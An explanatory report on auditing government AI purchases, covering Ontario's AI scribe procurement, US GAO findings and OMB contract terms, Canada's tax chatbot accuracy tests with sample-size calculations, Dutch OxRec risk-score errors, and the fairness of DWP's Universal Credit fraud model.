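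On two other points, Supply Ontario relied entirely on what vendors told it. It accepted, without supporting evidence, their confirmation that they stored and processed data in Canada. It also asked them to describe their controls for bias but not to supply test results. A vendor whose scribe misheard patients with certain accents could therefore have received full marks on bias for a well-written description.

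All of this is self-attestation, and an auditor can refute a claim based on it without showing that any vendor lied. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, a public page about the list, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". According to the auditors, bidders could offer a timeline instead, and 11 of the approved vendors had provided no certificate. The page therefore misleads clinics about what Supply Ontario had seen. The claim that the products "meet provincial requirements" is harder to judge. If vendors could meet a requirement with a declaration, the claim may be literally true but give a doctor very little information.

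Self-attestation is cheap enough for small companies, and a false declaration may give the buyer grounds to end the contract. But it gives the buyer little protection unless somebody checks a few of the declarations. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, reported that one approved vendor's site carried testimonials from what appear to be nonexistent doctors. A buyer should hesitate to accept that company's unsupported word on security, although the testimonials don't show that its product writes bad notes.

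Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, draw a similar conclusion in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*. They argue that the press paid too much attention to invented details in the notes, and that the most significant finding was the reliance on vendors' own reports. They are right about security and bias, where the buyer had little other evidence. The record on accuracy is more damaging, because the buyer's own evaluators had written down the errors and the products still passed under the scoring rules.

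### What the file leaves open about clinics

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings. According to CJME radio, he said the errors had occurred only during testing and that doctors always review the notes. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, replied that the tools were in use and that her own doctor had used one during her visit.

Both were partly right. The errors did come from the buyer's tests, and the auditors did not measure how often scribes make mistakes with real patients. The tests are also old. OntarioMD dates the start of the procurement to November 2024, and the list took effect in April 2025, so vendors have had plenty of time to change their products, for better or worse. But the minister had no better evidence to offer. The

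products on the list were the ones that had failed parts of the test, and the claim that errors appeared only in testing is not reassuring unless someone has looked for them since.

The doctor's review is the more important part of his defence. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to check each note, and a careful doctor would probably notice a drug they had not prescribed. An omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page shows it. The scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note, so the province could not use confirmations to show how often doctors reviewed their notes. To test whether the review works, an auditor would need a sample of recordings made with patients' consent, the scribe's first drafts, and the notes the doctors filed.

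Crawford also said that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week on average. The procurement file contains no evidence on doctors' working time, so auditors cannot use it to confirm this claim.

The file does not show that the province was wrong to create the list, because even a weak check may have been better than none. If Supply Ontario had insisted on notes without errors, it would have approved no vendors, and doctors could still have bought scribes that no public body had examined. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and sent it to current and former staff. The auditors' criticism still holds, because the public statements described a strong check.

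Supply Ontario accepted most of the other recommendations. It said that all current scribe contracts now require a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report, including those for products that doctors already use. It will require bias test results in future AI procurements, but it promised only to look into whether it is feasible to make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. None of its replies commits the 20 vendors to another accuracy test.

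An earlier opportunity for such a test had passed. In January 2026, four months before the audit appeared, Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list to new vendors only, so those already approved did not have to compete again. By July the list had 29 vendors, but the auditors' findings cover only the original 20.

### Thirteen American purchases

Ontario's auditors could compare the buyer's records with public promises because the buyer had put its requirements in writing, run tests and kept the scores. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes federal purchases for which some of those records never existed. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements dated between September 2018 and February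 2025 and interviewed the officials involved.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Officials buying a Veterans Affairs system that helps assess benefit claims told GAO they had struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. Even if every bid in such a purchase was scored, an auditor may learn little from the scores, because the people who chose the criteria did not know what a good system would have to do.

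Some agencies had set no requirement. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. In such a purchase, the auditor has no promised accuracy level to compare with the chatbot's answers. The Defense Department wanted Maven, which analyses images to identify potential targets, quickly, so it first funded the technology without well-defined requirements. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They added performance requirements to later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

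Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services. An agency that buys AI as a service typically pays for access to a model that the vendor runs and can change. GAO found that buying a service was often the better approach, because models need continual assessment and officials thought the quality of the vendor's support affected results more than the algorithm did. But it also makes an auditor's work harder, because the purchasing file describes the model the agency chose, and a year later the agency may be using a different one under the same contract.

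The Defense Department also uses "other transaction agreements", which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production. These agreements are mostly exempt from the federal acquisition rules. In July 2025 the department signed them with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements can attract companies that dislike the government's usual terms. But they don't always include the clauses that are standard in an ordinary contract, such as those for overseeing costs, so officials have to decide which protections to add. An auditor has to read each agreement to find out what rights the government kept.

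GAO's main criticism was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials did not record any lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials noticed that the model was poor at telling types of dwelling apart but did not document this, and FEMA kept using the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the model.

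FEMA's records contained no trace of the dwelling problem, which GAO learned about by asking. Procurement files are therefore much better evidence of what officials required and received than of what they noticed later.

Most of GAO's account of these difficulties comes from the officials, and the 13 cases cannot represent all federal purchases. The evidence is stronger for its finding that the four agencies had no formal requirement to record lessons learned, because GAO checked their policies. GAO recommended that each agency add one, and all four agreed. It lists the recommendations as open. GAO did not set out to test whether the 13 systems worked.

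### Contract terms that make a later audit possible

Auditors who arrive two years after a purchase can examine only what the contract allowed the agency to keep, see or test. FEMA faced such limits with two of its tools. It could not share the damage model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights. For a tool that helped to draft disaster plans, FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but that contract did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

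In April 2025 OMB told agencies what to put in such contracts. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, made some terms mandatory and left others to the agencies' judgment:

| Contract term | What it allows later | What the memo tells agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Comparing the system's outputs with what actually happened | Must set out who owns and may use what |
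| Testing rights | Repeating the vendor's tests or running new ones | Must be able to evaluate the system regularly |
| Logs | Tracing an output to a date, a version and a decision | No express term, though it encourages documents for tracking performance |
| Notice of changes | Matching each test result to the version tested | Should consider requiring notice of new AI features |

The section on testing is the most useful to an auditor. An agency that carries out an independent evaluation must choose the test data itself. The data must resemble the data in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see them. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then watch closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". If Ontario had followed these rules, it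 would have tested the scribes on recordings that the vendors could not access, or at least supervised the vendors while they produced the notes.

Contracts also must not stop an agency from sharing internally how a vendor tests its product or what the tests found. Once the results are in the agency's files, GAO can get them through its ordinary right to agency records, without arguing with the vendor.

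The memo's "should consider" is too weak for notice of changes. Suppose a welfare department tests a fraud model in January and finds it wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest claimants. The vendor replaces the model in March without telling anyone, complaints rise in May, and an auditor arrives in September. The January result no longer describes the model in use. The auditor can test it, but cannot tell whether the complaints came from the new model, a change in the claims or something the staff did. With a dated notice and logs that record the model version, the auditor could compare error rates before and after the change.

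The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews them after that date. All 44 contracts and agreements in GAO's review were made before then. The memo exempts national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The second exemption may cover much of the AI that officials use every day.

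Standard clauses could spare each agency from negotiating these terms alone, and officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that such clauses would help. In March 2026 GSA proposed one that contracting officers would have to insert in contracts for AI capabilities, according to its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *AI for Government* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the draft covered data use, performance standards and the management of changes, and would override the vendor's own licence terms on AI. In June GSA issued a revised proposal, which was not yet final. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes it as a set of duties for contractors that process government data with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

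Terms that help an auditor can conflict with other things a buyer wants. Supply Ontario requires scribe vendors to store logs for a long time for auditing, but it also says the products should destroy their notes once a doctor has reviewed them and copied them into the patient's record. Destroying the notes protects patients if someone breaks into the vendor's systems, but it also removes the draft an auditor would need to see what the doctor corrected. A buyer could keep most of the protection by having the software count the changes a doctor makes to each note and store full drafts only for a small sample of patients who have agreed to it.

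## Testing whether a system gives correct answers

If an agency buys a system without securing the right to test it, auditors may still be able to use it as ordinary users. They can ask a public chatbot or helpline questions and check the answers against the law, which takes only a telephone or a web browser. They can also repeat the agency's own check by redoing its marking or calculation on the same cases. For this they need the agency's records of the check, which they can usually demand. Neither method requires the vendor's permission or the model's code.

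Auditors can repeat the agency's test (re-performance) to check whether its figure is right for the cases it picked. They can also use the system as the public does, to see what answers people get, including on questions the agency never thought to check.

### Test calls and second marking

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada used both methods in its October 2025 audit of the tax agency. In the 167 test calls, the auditors marked each answer for accuracy and completeness. Agents answered only 17 per cent of individual tax questions accurately. On benefits, 56 per cent of the answers were accurate but only 33 per cent were complete.

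The auditors did not publish their questions or marking key. They wrote that they asked "a maximum of 5 questions", which could mean five per call or five in all. If it was five in all, agents heard the same one or two questions about individual tax repeatedly, and a single hard question could explain much of the 17 per cent.

Recordings of real calls suggest that the test questions were harder than usual. Agents in the recordings answered general questions accurately 50 per cent of the time on individual tax, 89 per cent on benefits and 80 per cent on business tax, compared with 17, 56 and 54 per cent in the test calls. The recordings are weak evidence, because the auditors listened to 51 in each area and only about a fifth of calls are general, which leaves roughly ten per area. Five correct answers out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Still, accuracy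 was higher in the recordings in all three areas, and even 50 per cent would be poor for a tax authority.

For the re-performance, the auditors marked 51 calls that the agency's own evaluators had already marked. On individual tax, the evaluators had rated 87 per cent of the calls accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 84 per cent accurate and 74 per cent complete. On benefits, the evaluators had rated 80 per cent accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 80 per cent accurate and 60 per cent complete. The agency's marking was fairly reliable on accuracy but not on completeness. The published percentages fit a split of 31 calls on individual tax, 10 on benefits and 10 on business tax. If that was the split, the evaluators' 100 per cent and the auditors' 90 per cent for accuracy on business tax differed by a single call.

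### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors asked the chatbot Charlie two questions on each of the three subjects. It answered two of the six accurately, while other public AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five accurately.

An auditor can judge such a result by asking how often it would occur if the agency's claim were true. If a chatbot's true accuracy is *p*, the chance that it gets exactly *k* of six random questions right is C(6,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(6 − *k*), where C(6,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from six. Adding the chances for zero, one and two right answers gives:

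- about 0.1 per cent if the true accuracy is 90 per cent
- about 7 per cent if the true accuracy is 70 per cent

Statisticians commonly reject a claim if a result as poor as the one observed would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring were the claim true. Six questions could therefore be enough to reject a claim of 90 per cent accuracy, but they were not enough to reject the agency's figure of 70 per cent for Charlie. Six more questions could have been enough. If Charlie had got 4 out of 12 right, the chance of a result that poor at 70 per cent accuracy would have been about 1 per cent.

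The comparison with the other tools is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if Charlie were just as good as the others, a gap of this size on the same six questions would occur by chance at least one time in eight.

All of these calculations wrongly assume that the six questions were a random sample of what people ask. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions. Those made up a third of the test but a much smaller share of the questions Charlie receives. Nardi reported that users asked it hundreds of thousands of questions about individual tax before the 2025 filing deadline and more than 430,000 about the agency's electronic services, but only thousands about business income tax.

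The mix of questions in a test can greatly change the result. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time on individual tax, 40 per cent on benefits and 20 per cent on business tax. A test with equal numbers of questions on each would put its accuracy at 47 per cent. But if 90 per cent of users' questions concern individual tax, 7 per cent benefits and 3 per cent business tax, users get right answers 75 per cent of the time. Both averages are correct, but a business owner would care more about the 20 per cent accuracy on business tax.

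The auditors also did not separate wrong answers from failures to answer. Nardi wrote that Charlie gave the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time, a stronger claim than the audit makes. An auditor should count the two separately, because a user can look elsewhere if a chatbot says it cannot help with business tax, but a false filing deadline may lead to a penalty.

Auditors can get a more realistic set of questions from the public. Which?, the British consumer organisation, put common tax questions from its readers to the chatbot in the government's GOV.UK app. The operator keeps the chatbot's conversation logs for 12 months, so an auditor with access could draw a random sample of real questions and mark the answers people received.

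### How many questions are enough

To test a claim about average accuracy, an auditor needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² randomly chosen questions, where *p* is the expected accuracy and *m* is the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence. If the expected accuracy is 90 per cent and the margin is 3 percentage points either way, the auditor needs 385 questions.

Safety claims often concern rare events, so they need a different calculation. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is 0.999 to the power *n*, and it takes about 3,000 trials for that chance to fall below 5 per cent. By the same 5 per cent standard, an auditor who saw no harm in six trials could rule out only rates above about 39 per cent.

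| What the auditor wants to show | Random trials needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of about 90 per cent, within 5 points | 139 |
| Accuracy of about 90 per cent, within 3 points | 385 |
| Accuracy of about 90 per cent, within 1 point | 3,458 |
| Accuracy of about 70 per cent, within 3 points | 897 |
| Harm in fewer than 1 in 100 uses, if none occurs in the test | 299 |
| Harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, if none occurs in the test | About 3,000 |
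| Harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, if one occurs in the test | About 4,750 |

An auditor who wants separate figures for individual tax, benefits and business tax needs the full number for each, so 385 becomes 1,155.

Samples of this size are easier to test with a chatbot than with a helpline. The Canadian auditors' general enquiry calls lasted 50 minutes on average, mostly waiting, so 150 of them took about 125 hours. A chatbot replies in seconds, and most of the work is establishing the right answers, which requires someone who knows tax law. At ten minutes per answer, marking 385 answers would take about 64 hours, roughly half the time the auditors spent on the telephone.

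Testing a system on more questions reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the auditor draws the questions from the wrong pool, as Ontario's buyers may have done with the two recordings they used to test AI scribes, a larger sample does not fix that problem.

### Charlie's replacement

CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes the Charlie chatbot in the audit as rule-based, meaning that it picks its replies from prepared scripts. The Canada Revenue Agency was already trying out a generative version, which composes its own replies. The Anchor, a local news outlet, reports that this trial began on 24 March 2025, in the middle of the auditors' test calls. In its material for the parliamentary hearing, the agency said the generative chatbot had given more than 1.5 million answers between April and August. By the time the auditors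 published their report, many taxpayers had been using a different chatbot from the one it covered.

In November 2025 the agency replaced the old Charlie with the generative version, and planned to increase the number of web pages it could draw on from 6,000 to more than 18,000. The accuracy figure of about 90 per cent comes from tests before release. Nardi reported that the agency told Parliament it could not precisely determine how many answers were correct in real use without reviewing every transcript.

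That is true of the exact accuracy, but an estimate is enough. A random sample of 385 transcripts would give the accuracy to within about three percentage points. The agency already judges its telephone agents from a sample of their calls.

Another part of the Canadian government has done something similar with AI Answers, a trial chatbot that draws on the web pages of dozens of government institutions and has tailored instructions for ten of them, including the tax agency. Canada.ca (2025), the government's website, reports 7,851 questions over three trials, of which experts evaluated 30 per cent, or about 2,350. Measured accuracy rose from 94 per cent in the first trial to 96.7 per cent in the third. The operator produced these figures itself, so before relying on them an auditor should re-mark a sample from the large set of evaluated answers.

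No official body appears to have since checked how accurate the new tax chatbot is in use. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure held, about 65,000 of its answers were inaccurate, or twice as many if the true figure was 80 per cent.

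According to a summary of the article *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, the tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong answer, though it also struggled with vague questions. This result is weak evidence for 90 per cent accuracy, because a chatbot with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would get at least eight out of nine right about one time in five.

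To check the 90 per cent claim, an auditor could start by re-performing the agency's test. The agency should be able to supply the questions, the answers, the marks and the version of the chatbot it tested. The auditor could re-mark a sample and compare the questions with those the public asked in the 2026 tax season, because developers may well have tested the chatbot on clear, complete questions, which taxpayers don't always write.

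### How updates date a finding

The audit's result of two out of six applies to a chatbot that the agency has since retired. It is still evidence of what taxpayers received in 2025, and MPs can fairly ask why the agency offered taxpayers such a tool. But it doesn't refute the agency's claim of 90 per cent, because that claim was about the new chatbot and the auditors tested the old one.

Replacing a whole product is easy to notice, but an operator can also alter a chatbot's answers by switching the underlying model, rewriting its instructions or adding web pages. AI Answers was designed to work with different models. The version its team describes used GPT-4.1, so the accuracy figures for that version may not hold with another model. Changes in the law also matter. If Parliament amends a tax credit, an unchanged chatbot can become less accurate, and the auditor's marking key goes out of date.

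Auditors can keep their results up to date by repeating a test after each change to the system. Asking both versions the same questions is efficient because neither gets an easier set. With a new random set each time, an auditor would need nearly 700 questions per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. Since a generative chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, the auditor should also ask some questions several times.

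If an auditor reuses questions that the agency knows, the agency can correct the answers to those questions and leave the rest alone. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check the auditor's marking, which nobody can do for Charlie's six. A reasonable compromise is to publish the questions after each test and keep a second set secret for the next one.

An audit finding about how the agency tests its chatbot may stay valid longer than any accuracy score. If the agency retests the chatbot after every update, on questions drawn from real use, an auditor can repeat one of those tests and have some grounds for trusting the next. Without such retesting, the agency's published accuracy figure will be out of date after the next significant change.

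### Recalculating a Dutch risk score

An auditor can look up the correct answer to a tax question. A score for the risk that a suspect will reoffend is harder to check, because nobody knows the outcome when the score is given. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate, which supervises the country's justice and migration services, published an investigation of such scores. The inspectorate is not an audit office, but an audit office with the same access could use its methods.

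*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, concerns the three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service. Their staff must use an algorithm called OxRec in every case on which they advise prosecutors and courts. OxRec uses 13 characteristics, such as age, previous violence and drug use, to calculate the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. It rates the risk of general reoffending as low below 30 per cent, medium from 30 to 50 per cent, and high above 50 per cent. Staff used it about 43,500 times a year.

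The inspectors had begun with concerns about possible discrimination, which a law professor had raised in 2020. They also read the program code, the design documents and the history of changes to the software, and compared the code with the formulas that OxRec's developers had published. They found three errors, all dating from its introduction in 2018:

1. The service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison, so the software underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for the others.
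2. The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, they ended up with the right formula after all.
3. The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, which made the risk for drug users too low.

The service had also left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which the developers had included as a risk factor, so the software treated everyone as free of it.

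To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did. For general reoffending, the software put 14.4 per cent of the combinations in a risk category that was too low and 6.7 per cent in one that was too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6 per cent in the wrong category.

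For general reoffending, the inspectors' total of 21 per cent is a share of input combinations, and a combination that fits almost nobody weighs as much as one that fits thousands of people. The share among real cases could be higher or lower. The figure is easy to misread: DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", and the inspectorate's own press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), refers to about a quarter of recommendations. If the share among real cases were also 21 per cent, about 9,000 people a year would have received the wrong category. The service could find the actual share by rerunning the correct formula on its stored cases.

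Here, too, "wrong" means only that the score differs from the one the formula should give. The inspectors relied on the developers' earlier study for evidence of how well the formula predicts reoffending. When a person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score in about 75 per cent of pairs in the original Swedish data and 68 per cent in Dutch data. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. The inspectors found no coding errors in three other algorithms, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. For two of those, they found no evidence that anyone had checked the predictions on Dutch offenders, so the predictions may be poor even if the code is correct.

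Probation staff used the faulty version of OxRec for seven years without anyone discovering the errors. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgment matched its result in 78 per cent of cases. A score of 34 per cent looks as plausible as one of 39 per cent, so neither ordinary use nor human review was likely to expose the errors.

The formula was public, and the inspectors concluded that the software had never produced exactly the intended probability. An auditor with the inputs and results of a few real cases could therefore have calculated the scores by hand and seen that they did not match, without reading any code. This test needs far fewer cases than a test of a chatbot, because one clear mismatch disproves a claim that software follows a fixed formula. The auditor would then need the code to find the cause, and the change history to show that the errors went back to 2018.

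The inspectors did not examine how the errors affected the service's advice or the courts' decisions. According to DutchNews.nl, the service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. Her view cannot be confirmed without recalculating cases.

The service has stopped using OxRec for now. The Dutch justice ministry wants to bring it back once the service has made all the improvements, and expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026. The inspectors recommended that the service verify the software after every change to the algorithms. It could do that by rerunning the 2.9 million combinations.

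## Testing whether a system treats groups fairly

Software with no coding errors can still make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. To check for this, an auditor has to count the mistakes separately for each group. The auditor therefore needs to know which group each person belongs to, and which of the people the system flagged had done nothing wrong.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published some of these figures for a fraud model it uses on requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP has used a machine learning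 model since May 2022 to pick out requests that may be fraudulent.

The model gives each request a score for the probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment while a caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model sent them the case.

### Assurances without figures

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) warned that DWP had only a limited ability to monitor the model for bias. DWP had not collected enough data about claimants, and for security reasons it stored some of the data it did have separately from its fraud analysis platform. It told the NAO that it planned to move those data soon. The NAO's summary gave no figures for any group.

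DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but did not publish the results. It told Parliament in its annual report that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers". In December 2024 a minister, Andrew Western, said in a written answer that publishing the model's equality impact assessment would make it less effective against fraud.

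DWP could still share the results with people who can read them confidentially. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that the Committee of Public Accounts asked DWP in January 2025 to share them, "in confidence if necessary". DWP briefed the committee's members privately in June. Until then, MPs had only DWP's conclusion from its own calculations, which is self-attestation.

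### What DWP's figures show

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July, is a fairness assessment for 2024–25. DWP's analysts calculated all the figures. For each group, they measured how often the model flagged requests as high-risk and how often a flag was right. They counted a flag as right if the caseworker then refused the advance. They divided each result by a comparison group's result, so 2 means twice as likely and 0.5 means half as likely.

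| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
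| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. An auditor can use these thresholds as criteria because DWP chose them.

The model flagged people over 45 more often than those aged 35 to 44, but its flags for them were less often correct. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it would expect for these groups. The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over is less reliable than the figures for those aged 55 to 65, because the older group made only 0.1 per cent of the requests. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, and a larger share of those flags were wrong, so the risk of a mistaken flag was more than 2.8 times as high.

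The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were right about as often for both groups. Because a similar share of flags was wrong in each group, a request from a non-UK national was about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged by mistake. Comparing only how often flags were right would miss this difference.

DWP saw no problem with couples because it treated its two measures as consistent if they fell on the same side of 1, and for couples both were below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and those flags were only a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal. Multiplying the two published ratios shows that, per request, couples were about a fifth as likely as single people to be flagged and then refused. If flags had followed fraud as closely as DWP's definition of a good result implies, the model would have flagged far fewer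 couples.

All the figures for correct flags depend on the caseworkers' decisions. If caseworkers were more willing to refuse foreign claimants, flags against non-UK nationals would look more accurate than they were. Hiding the model's score from caseworkers does not prevent this, because they still review the claimant's details. An auditor could ask a second caseworker to decide a sample of the same cases with nationality removed.

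### Characteristics that DWP could not test

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including sex, race, religion, age, disability and marriage. DWP tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It asks claimants about other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, but uses the data only if at least 70 per cent of people answer. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered.

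DWP added nationality, couple status and reported illness to learn more about the model, but warned that they cannot stand in for protected characteristics. An illness may not meet the legal definition of disability, for example, and a couple may not be married. Section 9 of the Act defines race as including nationality, so DWP's claim that nationality is not a protected characteristic is doubtful. The ratio of 2.27 may therefore matter more in law than DWP suggests.

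Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". These systems are hard to test with DWP's existing data, but an auditor has other options.

One way to deal with missing answers is to calculate the range of results they could produce. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 state their ethnicity and 150 of those belong to a particular minority. The minority makes up 15 per cent of the people flagged if none of the other 400 belong to it, and 55 per cent if all of them do. If the auditor knows from fuller data that the minority makes only 10 per cent of all requests, the model flags it disproportionately whatever the missing answers are. If it makes 30 per cent of requests, the auditor cannot tell. Even at DWP's threshold of 70 per cent of answers,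 the range would be 30 percentage points wide.

The auditor could also survey a random sample of claimants, including some the model had not flagged, and promise to keep the answers from fraud investigators. People may be more willing to disclose their religion to an independent office than to the department that decides whether to pay them.

### What the NAO added

In October 2025 the National Audit Office (NAO) reported DWP's results to Parliament. According to its description of its methods, the NAO used the published figures, reviewed unpublished papers on DWP's fairness assessments and interviewed officials. The description does not mention any recalculation. The NAO could have asked for the counts of requests, flags and refusals and recalculated the results from them. This would have been much less work than the Dutch inspectors' recalculation of 2.9 million risk scores.

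The NAO did interpret the results more bluntly than DWP. It called older claimants and non-UK nationals "over-referred", whereas DWP had written about inconsistencies between measures. It also pointed out that people who are flagged have to find and supply extra evidence, even if they eventually get the money. But it named only the two problem areas DWP had already identified, and did not mention the result for couples.

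DWP promised to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), which the Comptroller and Auditor General signed on 9 July 2026, does not mention the model. It covers the total amount of fraud and error in benefits, so it neither supports nor undermines any claim about fairness. On 10 July, DWP wrote to MPs about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), and the committee published the letter in September.

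Other bodies may rely on an audit report for assurance about things the auditors did not check. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP showed IMA staff classified information and referred them to an NAO report on DWP's accounts that had "assessed" the use of machine learning. The IMA took no further action. DWP may have meant the NAO's 2023 report, which found gaps in the monitoring of bias.

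The IMA was also reassured that the model does not use nationality, "or similar", as a risk factor. That does not explain the ratio of 2.27, because a model with no data on nationality can still flag one nationality more often if it uses details that are more common among people of that nationality. The classified material may have covered this, and the ratio for European citizens may be lower than for all non-UK nationals. The IMA did not address either point in its published reasons.

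### Why auditors need to check the requests that passed

Part of DWP's defence is that some groups may submit fraudulent requests more often than others. Nobody can test this by looking only at flagged requests. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each make 10,000 requests. The model flags 400 from A, and caseworkers confirm that 120 are fraudulent. It flags 800 from B, and caseworkers confirm that 160 are fraudulent. The model flags B's requests twice as often and wrongly stops 640 of them, compared with 280 of A's.

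Group B may have more fraud than group A, or the model may flag B's requests more readily. To find out which, the auditor needs caseworkers to review a random sample of the requests the model passed, as carefully as they review the ones it flagged. This is the same kind of check as for CISA's privacy tool. The table shows two possible results from checking one in ten of the passed requests.

| | Group A | Group B, first possibility | Group B, second possibility |
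|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Fraudulent | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly stopped | 280 | 640 | 640 |
| Frauds found in the random check | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Estimated frauds missed | 80 | 240 | 40 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Share of fraud that the model catches | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of legitimate requests wrongly stopped | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.5% |

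The flagged requests from B are identical in both columns. In the first, B has twice as much fraud as A, so the agency can argue that B should receive twice as many flags. In the second, the two groups have the same amount of fraud, so that argument fails. The check is precise enough to tell the two cases apart, because finding 24 frauds implies that roughly 155 to 355 were missed in total, while finding 4 implies roughly 10 to 100.

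Under the first possibility, even an improved model could not satisfy every definition of fairness. Suppose engineers adjust it so that, for both groups, it catches 60 per cent of the fraud and 30 per cent of its flags are right. For B, it then flags 800 requests, of which 240 are fraudulent, out of 400 frauds in total, and 560 are legitimate. Those 560 are 5.8 per cent of B's legitimate requests, twice the rate for A.

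The engineers could instead limit the rate of wrong stops in B to A's 2.9 per cent. If the model still caught 240 frauds in B, it could wrongly stop only about 274 of B's requests. But 47 per cent of its flags would then be right for B and only 30 per cent for A, so a flag would be stronger evidence of fraud in B than in A.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. If *b* is the share of requests that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud that the model catches and *p* the share of its flags that are right, then:

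share of legitimate requests wrongly stopped = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

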